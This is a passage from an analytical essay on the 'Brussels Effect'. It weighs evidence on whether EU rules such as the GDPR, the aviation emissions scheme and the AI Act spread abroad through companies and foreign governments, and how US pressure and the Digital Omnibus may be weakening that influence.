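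The choice of companies also affects the results. Mahieu and colleagues wrote to multinationals with customers on both continents, which are the most likely to have one procedure for everybody. Frankenreiter's sample included many websites with few European users. Counting websites also gives a small service the same weight as Google, and he acknowledges that four of the five largest online services chose global compliance. The share of people who were formally given the new rights could therefore be much larger than the share of companies that granted them.

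Websites also now routinely tell users apart by location. In almost a quarter of the visits that Yu and colleagues recorded, the website contacted a location service run by OneTrust, which sells consent-management software. Site owners can rent such a service instead of building one, which weakens Bradford's claim that data is hard to divide.

Companies can also withdraw privacy rights after granting them. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user request deletion of their personal information, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". The global policies of 2018 are therefore weak evidence of what companies do now. Yu and colleagues measured tracking only once, so their study cannot show whether tracking outside Europe fell in 2018 and later recovered.

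### Why governments copied EU law

American privacy law offers little support for Bradford's expectation that exporters will lobby at home for the EU rules they already follow. Marotta-Wurgler said in the 2024 interview that many federal privacy bills had failed. Frankenreiter suggests that large companies may have given Americans GDPR-style rights to persuade regulators that no new law was needed, which is nearly the opposite of what Bradford predicted. Davis thought that voluntary compliance could either help bring about a federal law or make one seem less urgent.

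The Commission's decisions on data transfers, called adequacy decisions, have had a clearer influence. They date from the 1995 directive. Mahieu and colleagues cite James Rule's finding that getting such a decision was a key concern when Canada drafted its federal privacy law. Canada passed the law in 2000, and the Commission recognized it in December 2001. Some legal scholars, including Kuner and Lynskey, regard these transfer rules as the main reason EU-style laws spread.

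Another scholar, Schwartz, emphasizes negotiations between the EU and individual governments and the appeal of the European model to foreign lawmakers. He argues that companies changed their policies because the law had changed, whereas Bradford expects companies to adjust first. The Canadian case supports Schwartz's view that the law changed first.

Governments also use the GDPR as a template, but they can copy its text much faster than they can build authorities capable of enforcing it. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR. Yu and colleagues report, however, that the Brazilian authority's penalties have mostly concerned data breaches, not tracking. South Korea also requires consent before tracking, yet about 76 percent of the popular South Korean sites Yu and colleagues tested connected to at least one tracker, and only 1.8 percent showed a banner. European authorities, by contrast,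 had issued 833 fines by March 2026, worth about €3 billion in total, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis.

The number of privacy laws is a poor measure of the EU's influence. According to *Automated Boilerplate* (Nenadic and Rodriguez, 2025), over 100 countries have such a law, and EU provisions influenced many of them. But some of what these laws share is older than EU data protection law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, published privacy guidelines in 1980. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a data protection treaty for signature in 1981. Two countries can have similar laws because both drew on these texts.

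Comparing the content of laws is more informative. Bradford, Adam Chilton, Katerina Linos and Alexander Weaver did this for competition law, where the EU and the United States offered rival models. Their 2019 paper, *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, coded countries' competition statutes and concluded that the European model had prevailed. Having two models to compare makes this stronger evidence than a simple count.

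### The Californian alternative

Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran argue in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that California, not the EU, drove the privacy laws of other American states. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets companies sell or share personal data until the consumer objects, whereas EU law generally requires consent before tracking. If the other states had copied the EU, one would expect their laws to require consent first.

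US state privacy laws mostly follow California's. Yu and colleagues describe the state laws as opt-out laws and list Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon as states that, like California, recognize Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells every website not to sell or share the user's data. The Texan legislature evidently had other states' laws in mind, since it requires companies to support such signals only if they already do so to comply with a similar law in another state.

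This supports Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran's account of where the states found their model. It does not show why the states legislated, or how much California drew on the GDPR. Like the GDPR, California's law gives people rights to see and delete their data, so European ideas may have reached other states through it.

California now has some influence on the EU. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* cites Global Privacy Control as proof that a browser signal can work. The EU is considering similar signals in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws.

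### What happened when Switzerland aligned its law

Switzerland is outside the EU but revised its privacy law in September 2023 to follow the GDPR closely. Nenadic and Rodriguez collected privacy policies about a week before the change and about a month after. They used the language model GPT-5 to check each policy for seven items, such as the purpose of processing and the right to deletion, after testing the method against 120 policies that people had coded.

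| Group of websites | Average share of items present, August 2023 | Average share of items present, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss sites with few EU users | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Swiss sites with more EU users | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| EU sites with few Swiss users | 76.4% | 76.3% |

The EU sites hardly changed, so the Swiss law probably caused most of the increase on the Swiss sites. The increase was modest, partly because many Swiss policies already contained what the GDPR requires. Some owners may also have updated their policies before August or after October, outside the period the study covered.

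Even after the revision, 61 percent of the policies on Swiss sites with few EU users mentioned the GDPR and only 41 percent mentioned the Swiss law. About 79 percent mentioned a right to deletion, although Swiss law does not require privacy policies to do so. Nenadic and Rodriguez count this as a de facto Brussels Effect.

Bradford's theory does not explain it easily, since a business with few European customers has little to lose by ignoring EU rules. A more likely reason is that small businesses copy what is available. About 18 percent of these policies stated that they were made with a generator, an online tool that assembles a policy from answers to a questionnaire. None of the EU sites used a Swiss generator, but some of the Swiss sites used German ones, so a Swiss shop can adopt the GDPR's wording because a German company's tool is convenient.

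## The AI Act and the political limits of the effect

In 2012 Bradford argued that other states and international institutions could do little to constrain the EU's regulatory power. *Exporting Standards* calls foreign governments "passive spectators", and Bradford explains why by considering what the American government can do. It can sue at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but WTO law mainly forbids discrimination, and most EU rules bind European companies too. Even winning may change little. The United States won its case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, but the EU kept the ban and put up with American retaliation.

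The remaining option for foreign governments is to threaten the EU with trade sanctions. Bradford thought that a trade war would usually cost the threatening country too much and that the sanctions would often break WTO rules.

Bradford expected the main limits on the Brussels Effect to come from inside the EU. As the EU grows, its members disagree more and find it harder to pass new rules, and voters who resent Brussels may want their governments to take powers back. She also saw slower dangers from outside, as companies may get better at making different versions of their products for different markets, and growing demand in China may make European customers easier to give up.

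Bradford's argument against threats assumes that the government making them weighs the harm of a trade war and cares about WTO law. A dispute over airlines tested her argument in the year her first article appeared.

### Emissions trading for foreign airlines

Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, companies need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2008 the EU decided to extend the scheme to airlines, including foreign ones. For any flight that took off from or landed at a European airport, the airline had to hand over permits covering emissions from the entire journey. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9 percent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, while 29 percent occurred over the United States, 37 percent over Canada and 25 percent over the high seas. An airline that refused to hand over permits risked a fine or a ban from European airports.

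Bradford uses the scheme as an example of technical non-divisibility, since an airline cannot comply for only the European part of a flight. It could stop on an Atlantic island to shorten the leg that counted, but passengers would prefer a direct flight. The example fits her theory less well than it seems to, because the law itself applied outside the EU: its text covered the emissions over Canada. A de facto Brussels Effect would have meant airlines buying permits for flights that never touched Europe, which they had no reason to do.

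Foreign governments resisted the application of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme to their airlines. According to *EU Emissions Trading Scheme and the Court of Justice* (2012), American opponents put the cost to US airlines at $3.1 billion in lost revenue between 2012 and 2020, and a bill in Congress directed officials to make sure that American carriers were not penalized. India also objected, and China forbade its airlines to pay, according to *International Flights Get Breather On EU Emissions Trading Scheme* in the business magazine Site Selection. There were also threats that foreign carriers would buy Boeing aircraft instead of Airbus.

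The EU Court of Justice rejected the legal challenge to the scheme, but the political challenge succeeded. In November 2012 the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" for a year on flights between Europe and the rest of the world, while keeping flights within Europe in the scheme. Its *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) cited progress towards a global agreement at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The campaign group Transport & Environment blamed international pressure, particularly from the United States. Both explanations can be true, since the pressure gave the EU a reason to want a global agreement.

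The pause is still in effect and ends on 31 December 2026, according to GreenAir News. ICAO has set up a scheme called CORSIA, in which airlines offset part of their emissions. In July 2026 the Commission concluded that CORSIA was not yet strong enough and proposed to widen the EU scheme again, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. From 2029 the scheme would cover flights that leave Europe for airports within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's geographical centre, according to the law firm Linklaters in *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System*. ICAO (2026) objected on the day of the proposal.

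That circle does not reach the United States, India or any of China's largest cities. The Commission has left out the routes that caused the trouble in 2012, except for business jet flights, which the proposal covers at any distance.

The EU became less willing to apply a strict rule during this dispute, even though Europe's market had not shrunk and airlines could not replace London or Frankfurt with destinations elsewhere. Bradford treats that willingness as a domestic choice, but here foreign governments changed it by making the rule more damaging for the EU to apply.

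### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act is a harder case for the theory than the GDPR, because the EU wrote it for an industry whose leading companies are mostly American or Chinese. It bans a few practices and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and health care. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

The Act binds any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and companies abroad whose systems produce output used in the EU. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's equivalent percentage is 4 percent.

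The AI Act applies in stages. The bans began in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, a date that many press articles still give, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would start them by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and by August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

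Companies have therefore had the least reason so far to obey the part of the Act that most resembles Bradford's classic examples, the detailed requirements for products sold to European customers.

### Forecasts and early evidence

In 2022, well before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung expected both forms of the Brussels Effect for parts of it. They thought multinationals would sell some EU-compliant AI products abroad where that was more profitable than making two versions. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, predicted a more limited effect the same year. He expected the Act to matter most for AI in internationally traded products and on online platforms, and much less for systems that a company builds for one local customer.

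Marco Almada and Anca Radu warned that the EU could end up spreading weaker protection of rights than it wants if other countries copied the AI Act's method. The Act borrows that method from product safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it. This works better for making toys and lifts safe than for preventing discrimination or limiting surveillance.

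The two 2022 forecasts concerned the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. A global effect now seems most plausible for these models. A developer usually trains one model and sells access to it in many countries, so it would be wasteful to test and document the model separately for Europe. By contrast, a company can easily switch off a facial recognition feature in Europe and leave it on elsewhere.

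The largest set of evidence so far is the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which examined what almost 3,000 companies had published about their use of AI. Only 13 percent said they aligned their strategy with a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those named the AI Act. A further analysis by the foundation found that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Euronews). The foundation called this a Brussels Effect that was visible but "not yet broad-based".

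The percentages make the number of companies sound larger than it is. Thirteen percent of 2,973 companies is about 386. About 205 of those cited the Act, and roughly 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU. About 34 of those 96 companies (35 percent) were American, and more than half of the American companies were in information technology.

A foreign headquarters does not exempt a company from the Act. An American software company with customers in Germany has to comply, and may be describing its legal duties when it cites the Act. Hajdari's article opens by stating that the companies in the count have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it binds companies outside the EU. The count therefore mixes companies that the Act binds with companies that have chosen it as a model, and only the second group would be evidence for Bradford's theory.

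A company can also cite a law without complying with it. Companies that mention the Act tend to have a published AI strategy and board oversight, and the non-EU ones do better on this than the European ones. Actual controls are much rarer, and only 12.4 percent of all the companies reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems. A better test would compare how one company treats customers in two markets, as Frankenreiter did with privacy policies.

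*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, takes the same figures as a sign that the Act could become the global default, because running separate systems for governing AI may be too complex and risky. But it notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only the services they offer in Europe.

### AI laws in other countries

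Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the Act's own reach abroad from its imitation by other legislatures, and gives Chile as an example of imitation. Laws and bills in South Korea, Brazil and California resemble the Act to very different degrees.

| Law or bill | What resembles the AI Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and health care; labels on AI-generated content; a local representative for large foreign providers | No list of banned practices; a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000 |
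| Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Banned uses and a high-risk category with duties to assess and document systems | A longer list of rights for people whom AI systems affect; payment to authors whose work developers use for training |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models must publish their safety measures and report serious incidents | Only the largest developers face the main duties; no rules on hiring or credit |

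Brazil's bill is the closest to the Act in structure. South Korea took the idea of regulating by risk but left out much of what makes the European law strict. Bradford described the Korean law in 2025 as "a version of the A.I. Act", which is fair for its categories but not for its penalties, since a fine of $20,000 does not deter a large technology company.

California's AI law draws more on US federal policy than on the EU's AI Act. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the AI laws of California and New York as broadly consistent with the Biden administration's approach. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold.

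None of these three cases clearly follows the sequence Bradford predicted, in which companies adjust to an EU rule and then lobby for it at home. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, before any duty under the AI Act applied. Its legislators may have used the European text as a template, but they cannot have been responding to exporters who already complied with it.

### Pressure from Washington

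By 2025 the United States was making the kind of threat that Bradford had thought too costly. The dispute mostly concerns two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms moderate content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms. The Signal's *Dependencies have become liabilities* (2026) lists the main events. In 2025 the EU fined Meta and Apple a combined €700 million, Google €2.95 billion and X €120 million. In December the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" against European measures. Days later the State Department imposed visa sanctions on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act.

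According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. In April 2026 another US official, Jacob Helberg, blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI.

In June 2026, on the podcast episode *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?* from the think tank Carnegie Europe, Bradford said that she could not have predicted how political EU rules would become when she wrote her books. The Trump administration has made them part of its trade and technology disputes, and Europeans now fear both tariffs and the loss of American security guarantees. She considers the security threat much more serious than the tariffs.

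Bradford's earlier argument did not account for a threat to withdraw military protection. She compared the cost of complying with EU rules to the cost of losing European customers, and she considered what a trade war would cost both sides. But a country that depends on another for its defence can also lose that protection, which market access cannot replace.

American companies have changed tactics too. Bradford told The Signal that for years they lobbied and sued but eventually complied. They then realized they could not alter European regulation on their own and enlisted the White House. This weakens the EU's regulatory capacity, because officials who expect retaliatory tariffs may hesitate to impose a fine even when the law allows it.

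American pressure can also undermine non-divisibility. In an interview with the technology consultancy Sogeti after the Omnibus proposal, Bradford said that companies used to apply the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but doing so might now get them punished elsewhere. A platform that removed hate speech worldwide to satisfy the EU could provoke Washington. She expects some firms to run separate versions for separate regions despite the expense. The EU could then still protect Europeans, but its rules would have less effect abroad.

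In January 2025, Fabian Zuleeg, who heads the European Policy Centre in Brussels, argued in *The Death of the Brussels Effect* that American politics was ending an influence that Europe's declining economic weight had already weakened. Bradford does not go that far. She points out that many American technology giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue in Europe and do not want to lose it. The United States also accounts for only 13 percent of the EU's trade. In her view, the EU has already tried making concessions, and each one invites another demand.

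Even so, Bradford takes the possibility of tech companies leaving Europe seriously enough to study it. Her list of works in progress includes a paper with Eileen Li called "Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit" (Bradford, 2026).

### Second thoughts in Brussels

In August 2025 Bradford still thought the EU would hold firm. Her New York Times article *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025) argued that the Brussels Effect could "at least partly" hold for AI. Meta had accused the EU of overreach, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. She thought they saw it as a chance to win users' trust and streamline their policies worldwide. She also noted that the EU had made no concessions on technology rules in its recent trade deal with the United States.

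Three months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *The New Rules of AI* (2025), besides the delay for high-risk systems, it would give providers of general-purpose models more time to update their documentation. It would also narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and make it easier to train models on such data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, called the proposals the "biggest attack on [Europeans'] digital rights in years".

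It is hard to tell how far Washington was responsible for this. Reuters reported that the Commission proposed the delay after objections from large technology companies. But CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from a think tank in Washington, notes that the Omnibus left alone the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the laws American officials complain about most. That it targeted the AI Act and the GDPR instead suggests that worries within Europe mattered at least as much as American pressure. A 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had described heavy regulation as an obstacle to innovation, and many European companies and politicians agreed.

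This fits Bradford's original prediction that the limits would come from within, though for a different reason. She had expected member states to quarrel over sovereignty, but the preference for strict rules has weakened instead. She disputes the diagnosis behind this change, and attributes Europe's lag in technology to fragmented markets, scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract talent. She told Sogeti that "the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us", and that reopening the AI Act so soon damages the EU's credibility while other governments are drafting their own laws and looking to Europe for direction. The Spanish research foundation Funcas similarly warns in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) that postponing key parts of the Act would weaken the EU.

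The EU's capacity to enforce the Act has meanwhile grown. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

These powers could extend the Act's influence beyond Europe. A company cannot easily use different safeguards for European and American tests of the same model. If the Commission made a developer change how it tests a model, the change would probably affect the model's users everywhere.

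### Borrowing from Australia and China

The EU has also begun to follow other countries' rules. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set age limits for social media accounts and restrict addictive design. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, argues in *Bye-bye Brussels Effect. Hello, Beijing Effect!* that the proposal draws more on Australian and Chinese rules than on the EU's tradition. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to children. Australia, by contrast, has required platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and China has restricted children's gaming for years.

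The ODI's title slightly overstates its evidence. European governments watched Australia's experiment with an age limit and decided to try something similar, which is voluntary imitation. In a de facto effect, platforms would have extended the limit to Europe of their own accord, and they did not. Age limits are also easy to confine to one country, since a platform can check where a user lives before checking their age. The KIDS Act does show that the EU is no longer always the strictest regulator. Even if the Act passes, though, a platform could apply it in Europe and leave teenagers' accounts elsewhere unchanged.
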